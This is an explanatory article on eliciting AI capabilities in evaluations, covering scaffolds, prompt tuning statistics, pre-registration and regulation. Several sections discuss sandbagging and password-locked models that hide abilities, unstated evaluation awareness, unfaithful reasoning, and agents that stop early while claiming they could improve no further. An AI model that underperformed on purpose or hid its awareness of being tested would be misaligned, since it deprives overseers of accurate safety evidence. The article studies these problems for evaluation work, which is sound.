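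Sometimes even the people who ran a test can't tell why scores failed to improve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that extra computation did little to raise scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. The models may have lacked the knowledge, which would be a limit on their ability. The problem may instead have been in the test setup, either because the automatic grader stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones or because the software around the models suited the task badly.

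### Five to twenty times the training compute

A gain of ten points may be easy to get on one test and very hard on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares techniques by how much more training computation would have produced the same gain. If a technique lifts a model to the score of one trained with five times as much computation, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

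In 2022, worked examples improved the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM's score on GSM8K maths problems more than growing the model to 540 billion parameters would have. Google had trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times the computation. The worked examples were therefore equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training computation. Practice examples were equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, but only about a twofold increase on two other tests.

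Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and several had a gain above 20. The techniques included web browsers, calculators, further training and ways to choose among many attempts, as well as prompts.

Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any single figure. They relied entirely on published results, which may favour tests on which a technique did well. A high figure can also mean that more training barely helps on a particular test. For a combination of further training and voting on competition maths, the method gave a gain of 1.2 million. The figure for PaLM's worked examples is probably too high as well, because the largest version had too little training for its size. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, step-by-step prompting gave smaller gains.

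The AI Security Institute has since written, citing only unnamed "research", that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The source is probably Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a web summary of the study by Davidson and colleagues. The summary describes the gains from some techniques as equivalent to "5 to 20x more compute".

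The study's gains did not all fall between five and 20. Some were higher, and practice examples gained only about 2 on some tests. The range also doesn't show how much a poor prompt lowers a model's test score. It covers many techniques besides prompts, and it expresses gains as equivalent increases in training compute. A fivefold increase might add two points to a model's score on one test and 20 on another.

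### From a raw model to a competent agent

METR (2024), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measured gains from elicitation directly. It tested agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and take a series of actions. The 195 tasks included solving programming puzzles, repairing faulty servers and answering questions that required web research.

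Before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks with a simple scaffold. The version released in June 2023 completed 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added tools, revised the prompts and had the model propose eight actions at each step, with a second model choosing the best. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the eight-point gain was not statistically significant.

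Most of the gain thus came from OpenAI's training, which an outside evaluator can't repeat. METR took its own small gain as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once it has been competently trained for such tasks. The evidence is limited because METR tried only some of the known techniques and spent just a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

Lowering the score was easier than raising it. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. The LangChain scaffold had performed very badly until METR gave it a way to shorten long outputs and stop commands that ran too long. METR concluded that slightly different prompts or scaffolds can easily reduce performance by accident.

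Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold improved the score about as much as all of OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 did, and far more than METR's own changes did. These measurements don't support Gringras and Salahshoor's reading of METR's 2024 work, which they cite as showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the version of the model.

### Do newer models still need careful elicitation?

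A capable model that reasons by default may need little help, at least with simple questions. As an earlier section showed, asking such a model to work step by step barely changes its score. The same may be true of some longer tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that the scaffold matters little on tests like SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software. The commenter doubts that the best commercial scaffolds could raise a score more than the move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 did.

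*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides evidence for and against this view. GAIA is a set of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and combining them with the contents of a file. Starace gave five models the same tasks under three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, it writes a full plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. In the third, the same model fills three separate roles, as planner, actor and reviewer.

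The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst scaffolds for the strongest model from each of three companies. A software fault cut off some attempts by Anthropic's models, so the table gives the figures with and without those attempts.

| Model | Easier tasks, faults counted as wrong | Easier tasks, faults left out | Harder tasks, faults counted as wrong | Harder tasks, faults left out |
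|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On the easier tasks, the scaffold made little difference to scores once the faults were removed. Even these small gaps may partly reflect chance, since the difference between the highest and lowest of three scores is never negative. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a 23-point gap on the same tasks, with faults counted as wrong.

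The scaffold mattered far more for Opus and Gemini on the harder tasks. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on it, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models tested, gained the most from scaffolds that made it plan. GPT-5.5 was hardly affected, so the size of the scaffold's effect doesn't depend on difficulty alone.

The software fault is an example of a false failure. It occurred mainly when Opus used the two planning scaffolds, with which it finished only about four fifths of its attempts on the harder tasks. Counting the unfinished attempts as wrong would have halved the apparent benefit of planning. But excluding them could exaggerate the benefit if the fault tended to occur during long, difficult attempts.

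Starace ran all five models with reasoning off, and turning it on might narrow the gap. ReAct also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so the figures don't isolate the effect of planning. None of these models is now its developer's newest, but the results are recent enough to show that elicitation still mattered after GPT-4.

The size of a gap also depends on the starting point. Starace cites Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. This is consistent with the LessWrong commenter's claim that there is little left to gain once a scaffold is good. But a casually chosen prompt may produce a score closer to 33% than to 62.2%.

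A poor scaffold distorts models' ranking less than their scores. Starace also describes a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds and eight sets of tasks. Scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed, but the models stayed in much the same order. Elicitation therefore matters less when comparing two models than when testing whether either can do a dangerous task.

### Agents that stop too soon

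Open-ended tasks add another cause of low scores, because the model has to decide when its work is good enough. In a case study from June 2026, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote instructions for a smaller model that composed poems. A judge with hidden preferences scored the poems, and the agent had to infer from the scores what the judge liked. The researchers limited how many scores the agent could request, varying the limit from 100 to 10,000 or more.

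The researchers told the agent that near-perfect results were possible and gave it general advice, such as to keep testing new ideas. They also replaced the agent with a fresh copy each time it submitted its work, and gave the new copy the previous agent's summary and files. Together, these two changes roughly doubled the final result at every budget.

Without such help, the agents used a smaller share of their budget as the budget grew. When the researchers told them to work harder after every submission, the agent wrote in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of ideas or could improve no further. On average, more than half of the budget was still unused. Requiring agents to use 95% of it before the final evaluation didn't solve the problem, because some used the remainder to test old instructions repeatedly.

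The encouraging note helped the agents learn more from each score, but it did not make them use more scores. It also worked on another company's model. With a budget of 1,000 scores, telling an agent based on GPT-5.5 that the task was learnable raised its result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' scale. A long instruction to try really hard had no such effect on the main agent, so being told that success was possible may have mattered more than the encouragement.

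That information is also a form of help, because the researchers knew that excellent results were possible and a user with a new problem often doesn't know this. The doubled result is relevant to what a determined user could get from the agent after learning that the problem has a solution. The lower result is closer to what the agent would achieve if left alone with the task. The study covers only one kind of task, so it shows that a large gap is possible in 2026 but not that gaps of this size are typical.

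### Abilities that prompts don't bring out

All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows the model's true best score. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed what each model could do, and the researchers then tried to recover that performance without the password.

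The main method was fine-tuning, a short period of further training on examples of the task. For programming and maths, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a full solution.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Solutions from a weaker model left performance well below the level the password unlocked, no matter how many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

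When researchers had no good examples but could tell which answers were correct, they rewarded the model for correct answers. This worked only if the model sometimes got an answer right before this training. On maths, a model that imitated a very weak one produced almost no correct solutions, so there was little to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not use these models to judge prompting, because they had made no special effort to make the models resist it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on models trained to hide an ability. They found that prompts were unreliable, while fine-tuning on one correct example restored full performance. The same fine-tuning sometimes improved models that had not been trained to hide an ability.

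An evaluator who sees a score rise after fine-tuning can't tell from that alone whether the model was hiding an ability, had one that the prompt failed to bring out, or learned something new. The difference matters little if the people who might misuse the model can fine-tune it too, but more if they can only send it prompts.

### When a low score supports a safety claim

A test score is normally a lower limit on what a model could do. But a developer may treat a low score as an upper limit on what the model will do in use, for example by releasing it with fewer safeguards because it did badly on a test of helping with cyberattacks. To justify that decision, the developer needs further evidence that nobody will get much better performance from the model.

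One concern in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is that a human user may be better than the evaluators at getting results from the model. To assess this, the developer can compare the skills and effort of the evaluators with those of likely users. If a hundred full-time experts fail to get dangerous help from the model, a lone attacker with less skill and time will probably fail as well.

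The comparison holds only while conditions stay the same, and better prompts and scaffolds may appear after the test. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test with the new methods and respond to the results. If anyone can download the model, the evaluators would have to be better at drawing out its abilities than everyone who will ever work on it, which no team can be.

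A model may also perform worse in the test than it will in use. It might avoid harmful tasks, imitate a human who would be bad at them, or deliberately underperform to seem safe, which researchers call sandbagging. To rely on prompts alone, a developer would have to identify the plausible reasons for underperformance, argue that helpful-only training has removed most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely.

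If a model holds back on many tasks, general training of this kind should correct that, because the training will probably include some of those tasks. A model that holds back only on the few most important tests could continue to do so after training. Redwood Research thought the models of its time were not capable of underperforming this selectively, but that judgement would need new evidence for each generation of models.

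If the developer can't rule out that the model is underperforming, fine-tuning it on the dangerous task may help. This works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, the training penalises it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. If the model underperforms on only one of the test tasks, the training would not penalise it for this and so would not correct the problem.

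Human examples can also set the standard too low. According to Redwood Research, agents on one test of AI research checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. Training an agent to imitate the experts could therefore replace a method that suits the agent with a less suitable one.

Outside evaluators often lack the time and access to test a model's ability thoroughly. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that in a few weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious problems but usually don't have time to build suitable scaffolds or repeat tests that went wrong. So a low score from a short evaluation is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a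 long one.

Because some of the gap will always remain unknown, Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protections before the measured score reaches a dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10% of attempts, and treated the warning level as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

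The size of the buffer a developer needs depends on how far the test understates the agent's ability. Suppose a developer considers an agent dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of tasks, and the agent completes 38% in testing. If better elicitation would add eight points, as in METR's experiment, the agent would reach 46% and stay below the limit. If it would add 28, the largest gap Starace found, the agent would reach 66%. The developer would therefore need evidence about the likely gap for this model on these tasks before using the 38% score to support a release. An agent that completed only 2% would stay below the limit in both cases, provided it failed because the tasks were too hard and not because of a refusal or a broken tool.

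## How should evaluators choose prompts and report results?

An evaluator who tries many prompts is less likely to understate a model's ability, but more likely to pick a prompt that scored well by luck. The usual protection is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists failing to keep these sets separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

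### From a claim to a score

Before writing any prompts, the evaluator has to state the claim that the test will check. For the train question, where the passenger arrives at 16:25 and the café shuts at 16:20, "the model is good with timetables" is too vague to test. A better claim is that the model can tell a passenger whether a shop will still be open, given a departure time, a journey time and a closing time, and without help in deciding what to work out. The last condition rules out a warm-up question, which would be allowed if the claim were about what a persistent user could get from the model.

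The questions also have to suit the person the claim is about. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often saw questions that read like an exam when they should have read like a real request.

Suppose the evaluator has 500 questions about trains and shops. The following procedure combines the practice of the AI Security Institute with the Network's guidance:

1. Divide the questions into an example set, a tuning set and a final set, with no overlap. Keep questions that differ only in their names or times together, because a prompt that fits one will probably fit the others.
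2. Take any practice examples from the example set.
3. Score a plain prompt on the tuning set as a baseline, then try to beat it. Do this separately for each model, and record each change, the reason for it and its effect.
4. Read the wrong answers, and repair any faults in the prompt, the software or the grading.
5. Freeze the prompt and the settings, then score the model on the final set, with several answers to each question.
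6. Read the wrong answers again, but leave the prompt alone.

If an evaluator dislikes the final score, improves the prompt and runs the final set again, the final set becomes a second tuning set. The evaluator then needs new questions to get a trustworthy score.

The Network suggests experimenting by hand on two to five questions and, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. In a test with 500 questions, a final set of 20% has 100 questions. If the model's true accuracy is 50%, a 95% confidence interval based on those 100 questions extends about ten percentage points either way. Narrowing that to five points would take nearly 400 questions. A test with thousands of questions needs a much smaller share for tuning.

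The fourth and sixth steps require the evaluator to judge why the model failed. If the software cut off the timetable or the connection broke, the wrong answer is not evidence about the model's ability, and the evaluator should fix the fault and rerun the question, even in the final set. If the model added the minutes wrongly, the evaluator can look for a better prompt during tuning but has to accept such mistakes in the final run.

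Some prompt changes help on certain questions but hurt on others. For example, an instruction to check every sum twice might prevent errors on questions about short journeys but use up the token budget on questions about long ones. The evaluator has to settle these trade-offs while tuning the prompt.

Evaluators should read some of the answers marked correct as well as those marked wrong. The grader may have accepted a wrong answer, or a model with internet access may have found the answer online. Looking for faults only among the answers marked wrong would bias the score upwards.

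Prompting can also affect grading. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen used a language model to grade open-ended answers and found that it graded significantly better with step-by-step prompting and practice examples. For each new model, their team typically had experts grade 50 answers to each set of questions and compared those grades with the automatic ones.

Their grader also had a separate grade for answers in which the model refused or didn't try. If a model gets 120 of 200 questions right and refuses 40, it scores 60% on all the questions but 75% on those it attempted. The evaluator can use the difference to estimate how much a prompt that avoids refusals might raise the overall score.

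Evaluators could keep tuning prompts indefinitely, but they can reasonably stop once they know of no easy change that would greatly improve the result. They can check this by asking another team to spend a few days trying to beat that result.

### The best of 20 prompts

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with each prompt. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. By chance, the model will score 45% with some prompts and 55% with others, and the evaluator will choose the prompt with the highest score.

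If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winning prompt will therefore look about nine points better than it is, with a score near 59%. The excess would be about six points with five prompts and more than 12 with 100.

In practice the errors are correlated, because every prompt faces the same questions. If the 100 questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which can't help one prompt beat another. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts inflates the winner's score. With equal correlations between all the prompts, the expected excess is 1.87 × 5 × √(1 − correlation):

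| Correlation between the prompts' errors | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 points |
| 0.5 | 6.6 points |
| 0.75 | 4.7 points |
| 0.9 | 3.0 points |

On 100 new questions, the winning prompt will score 50% on average, because its higher score on the tuning questions was due to chance. A drop of a few points from the tuning score to the final score is therefore normal. A much larger drop suggests that the evaluator fitted the prompt to particular tuning questions.

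If an evaluator asks each of 100 questions five times, the reduction in standard error depends on how much the model's answers to the same question vary. If the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the 500 answers cut the standard error from 5 points to 2.2. If it always gets half of all such questions right and always gets the other half wrong, the standard error stays at 5 points. In the second case, an evaluator who treats the 500 answers as 500 different questions will report far too narrow a margin of error.

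The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied generalised linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models can account for differences in difficulty between questions, and in many cases they estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

### Warm-up questions that give away the answer

Keeping the sets separate doesn't help if the prompt itself reveals the answer, and a warm-up question can reveal it indirectly. Suppose the test question is whether a train arrives before closing time. The warm-up question "When does the train arrive?" indicates what to calculate. "How many minutes after closing time does the train arrive?" also implies that the train is late, so the model can answer "no" without doing the calculation.

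A leak can also come from how the evaluator uses a warm-up question across the test. If the evaluator asks about the arrival time only in questions where the train is late, the presence of the warm-up predicts the answer. The same happens if neither the warm-up's answer nor the target question's answer ever changes, as in SimpleToM.

People who write a warm-up with the answer key in front of them can easily put a hint into it. Writing one wording from the claim alone and using it for every question is safer. The test should also include questions where the same warm-up leads to the opposite answer. For example, if the journey took 75 minutes instead of 95, the train would arrive at 16:05 and the passenger could buy coffee.

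To check for a leak, the evaluator can remove the timetable and closing time but keep the warm-up and the target question. A model that still answers well above chance must be getting the answer from something other than those facts. The evaluator can also ask an irrelevant question first, such as what colour the train is, to see whether just having an earlier exchange changes the score.

### Four conditions on the same questions

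A warm-up question and step-by-step prompting may help with the same difficulty or with different ones. To find out, an evaluator can ask the model every question in the final set four ways, using a direct-answer prompt and a step-by-step prompt, each with and without the warm-up question. Each version should run in a new conversation, with the same facts and token limit. An evaluator who tunes the wording should make the same number of attempts for each version, so that none gains an unfair advantage from extra tuning.

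In both warm-up conditions, the model should answer the warm-up with only a time. If it could write out the addition in that reply, the direct-answer version would contain written steps. The evaluator can collect the reply once and use it in both conditions. The evaluator should also switch off a reasoning model's reasoning, at least for the direct answers. If that is impossible, the nearest substitute is to compare low and high reasoning effort.

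Here are invented results for 200 questions:

| Target prompt | No warm-up | After the warm-up | Effect of the warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Step by step | 65% | 75% | +10 points |
| Effect of written steps | +25 points | +5 points | |

If the effects of the two kinds of help added up, the model would score 40 + 30 + 25 = 95% with both. It scores 75%, so the interaction is −20 points. The warm-up raises the score by 30 points for direct answers and 10 points for step-by-step answers, which gives the same interaction, 10 − 30 = −20.

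The negative interaction suggests that the two techniques often solve the same problem. A model that answers directly has to work out the arrival time and use it without writing it down, and either technique gets that time written down. In the second row, where the model can write out its steps, the warm-up adds only ten points. This suggests that the model fails to identify what to calculate much less often than an evaluator might conclude from the 30-point gain in the top row alone.

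A positive interaction would instead suggest that the model needs both to be told what to find and to have room to use it. For example, the scores might be 40% with neither the warm-up nor written steps, 42% with only the warm-up, 45% with only written steps and 75% with both. A warm-up can also lower the score, as it did with the paired prompts in the Director Task.

An interaction can also appear because scores can't go above 100%. If the warm-up raises direct answers from 60% to 95% and step-by-step answers from 90% to 98%, the interaction is −27 points. But the step-by-step score could rise by at most ten points, so this is weak evidence that the techniques overlap. Harder questions would give a clearer result.

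Because each question appears in every condition, the evaluator can count how many answers the warm-up corrected and how many it spoiled:

| Target prompt | Right both ways | Right only after the warm-up | Right only without it | Wrong both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70 | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| Step by step | 120 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

With written steps, the warm-up corrected 30 answers and spoiled 10, a net gain of 20 out of 200, or 10 points. The standard error is √(40/200 − 0.1²) / √200, or 3.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 16 points. If the evaluator had used two unrelated sets of 200 questions, the standard error would have been 4.6 points and the interval about 1 to 19. Asking the same questions with and without the warm-up makes the estimate more precise because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out.

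To get a margin of error for the interaction, the evaluator subtracts the warm-up's effect under one target prompt from its effect under the other, for each question. If the two effects vary independently, the standard error here is five points, and the interval runs from about −30 to −10. This margin is wider than for either effect alone, so a test large enough to show that a warm-up helps may be too small to show whether it helps less with written steps.

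Evaluators should look especially closely at the ten spoiled answers in each row. They may be random slips, or the warm-up may have changed how the model interpreted the target question.

### What written reasoning can reveal

The model's written reasoning can show how it interpreted the question. On the train question, the model might write that trains usually have a buffet car and conclude that the passenger can get coffee. Its answer of "yes" would be wrong because it misread where the passenger wants the coffee, not because it got the sum wrong. Qwen's reasoning in the Director Task showed the same kind of misreading.

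An evaluator can sort such passages into categories and then count how often each occurs. The people sorting them should not know which prompt produced which passage, because someone who expects the warm-up to cause misreadings may find more misreadings. If a language model does the sorting, people should check a sample of its classifications.

Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. It can be unfaithful by leaving out something that influenced the answer. For example, Turpin and colleagues' practice examples steered models towards "A", but the models' reasoning didn't mention this influence.

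There are good reasons to expect such gaps. Models learn from human explanations, which people often write after they have already decided on an answer. Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers then rewards a correct result, whether or not the preceding text describes how the model reached it. Some developers also withhold the reasoning or show only a summary written by another model, which may leave something out.

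A model's omissions are therefore weaker evidence than its statements. If it writes that the passenger wants coffee on board, that interpretation probably played some part. But a model may recognise that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness, without saying so. The Network makes this point and says that measuring unexpressed awareness is still an open problem.

Evaluators can test an explanation for a model's mistakes better by changing the prompt than by reading more of the model's reasoning. If the model made mistakes because it was considering the buffet car, replacing "Can the passenger buy coffee?" with "Can the passenger buy coffee at the station café?" should remove most of them. If most of the mistakes remain, the evaluator needs another explanation.

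Where the software allows it, the evaluator can also edit the reasoning. For example, if the model has written that the train arrives at 16:25, the evaluator can change this to 16:15 and let the model continue. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", it depends on the written time, though this doesn't prove that every other step was faithful. If the answer is still "no", the model may have noticed the error and redone the sum, or it may have settled on the answer without using the text.

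### Writing the plan down first

With four scores between 40% and 75%, an evaluator has a lot of freedom in choosing a headline result. A company could report the lowest score to make its model look safe, or the highest to make it look capable. Pre-registration limits this freedom by having evaluators record their plan before collecting data.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol with six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. At the end of the project plan phase, evaluators submit the plan to a repository that records the date. The plan can be public or private, so the protocol also works for tests whose questions would be dangerous to publish. Evaluators may depart from the plan, but they must explain each departure in their final report.

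The plan can specify how elicitation will work, even though nobody can know the best prompt in advance. For the train test, it would state the claim, how the questions will be divided, how many prompts to try in each condition, and the rules for rerunning or excluding answers. It would also name the main comparison, so that readers can tell whether the evaluator expected the interaction or noticed it afterwards.

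Carro and colleagues base their case mainly on medicine and psychology, where pre-registration tends to reduce false positives. They applied the protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical one, so it's too early to know how much PREP-Eval would improve AI evaluations. The UK institute already uses pre-registration and reports that it speeds up the work while maintaining quality.

In the Network's version, evaluators also draft the report of results before they start work with the model. It also calls for them to keep the full logs afterwards, along with a record of the settings they tried and rejected. The record should include the exact model version, the company that served it, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. The company matters because two providers can run the same model with different context limits or numerical precision.

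For the invented results above, a useful summary might read: "On 200 new questions, the model scored 65% (95% interval 58–72%) when we asked for written steps. Asking for the arrival time beforehand raised the score to 75%. We chose each wording from 20 candidates, using a separate tuning set." A reader could then see what help the model had, how uncertain the result is and how many wordings the evaluators tried.

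### Best performance and reliability

An average also doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, and a model that is right 90% of the time will do so only 66% of the time. For someone who wants to automate a task, consistency may matter more than whether the model can do the task at all.

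*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests measure the best a model can do and miss how often it fails at easy things. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model has to say how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They compared how often a model succeeded at least once in four tries with how often it succeeded consistently across attempts and variants.

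The top five models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. They could solve every family by the more generous measure, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter one. Across all 18 models, the two measures differed by 7.6 to 80.1 points.

These figures don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that cause failures. They started each family with a prompt that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose only prompts where a failure would look shocking. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols.

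Evaluators should report both a model's best result over several attempts and how consistently it answers correctly, because different uses depend on different numbers. If someone could misuse a model by trying four times and keeping the one answer that works, the best of the four attempts is the relevant result. A railway company that wants to answer passengers automatically needs to know how often the model gets the same question right every time, including when passengers word it differently. A prompt can also raise one number and lower the other, as Meincke and colleagues' finding about less consistent answers suggests.

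### What companies and governments ask for

AI companies set many of their own rules for these tests. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

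Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often used phrases such as "as appropriate" and defined thresholds with words such as "severe". Such wording makes under-elicitation hard to detect from outside. If a framework sets no score at which a model counts as dangerous, nobody can check whether a better prompt would have taken the model past that score. The study graded written commitments, however, and a company may test more carefully than it has committed to.

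California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A vague promise about elicitation would be particularly hard to enforce.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The elicitation must match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. A single prompt is unlikely to meet both requirements, since a skilled attacker and an ordinary customer ask in different ways.

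Its examples of methods include prompts, tools, fine-tuning and adjusting how much computation a model can use to answer. The Future of Life Institute compared these requirements with what companies had reported. For example, the institute lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and results over five attempts in some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

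The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. A developer could skip expensive elicitation for a model clearly too weak to be dangerous. Following the code is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), because companies may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later.

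US guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft that covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network based its own guidance partly on this draft, which calls elicitation "performance optimisation". During the consultation, Princeton University researchers submitted their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

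In November, NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, so participants' skill at prompting affects the result. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outside evaluators could not compare their methods with it.
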